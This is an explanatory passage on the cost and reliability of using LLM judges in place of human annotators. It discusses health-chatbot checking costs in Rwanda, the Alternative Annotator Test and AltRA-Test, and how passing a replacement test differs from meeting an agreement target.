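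*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, an earlier benchmark from the same project, estimates the cost of continuous human checking. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked a chatbot one question every working day and an evaluator checked every answer at a tenth of the study's rate, the bill would exceed $13 million a year. Adding a judge with 63.2% coverage at $0.12 per answer would reduce the bill to about $7 million, including the judge's fees, which would make up over a quarter of it. If the health ministry only wanted to know the overall error rate, a random sample of about a thousand answers would be enough, and checking it would cost under $10,000 even at the study's full rate.

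### When a judge can replace annotators outright

Some judges may agree with people well enough to label everything. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, using only a modest set of human-labelled examples. Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets and found that a model could sometimes replace the annotators, and that closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

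Their test requires the same annotators to label every item, but large projects usually divide the work among many people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It draws items at random from the labelled set, allowing repeats, and picks a fixed number of human labels for each. It then swaps one of those labels for the judge's. This gives an all-human panel and a mixed panel that includes the judge, and the test compares the agreement within each. After many such draws, it supports replacement if the mixed panel's agreement is no more than a set margin below the human panel's.

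The test often needs only about 100 items, or 300 human labels at three per item. If the judge passes, it can label all of a pool of 10,000 items, which saves 97% of the labels compared with one human label per item. The abstaining judge in the first table saves 60%.

But a judge can pass this test and still miss an agreement target. If one person in five dissents on every pair, a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with single labels 80% of the time, which is below a 90% target. Two people chosen at random agree only 68% of the time, so replacing one member of a three-person panel with the judge raises average agreement between members from 68% to 76%, and the judge passes easily. On an easy task where people agree with each other 99% of the time, a judge that matches them 95% of the time could fail the replacement test and still meet a 90% target on every item.

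The replacement test suits a developer who would otherwise have hired one more annotator and accepted that person's mistakes, while an agreement target is for someone who needs to limit disagreement however much people disagree among themselves. In *AltRA-Test*'s experiments with real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. If the judge fails, the developer can use the 100 labelled items as part of a calibration set and let the judge abstain.
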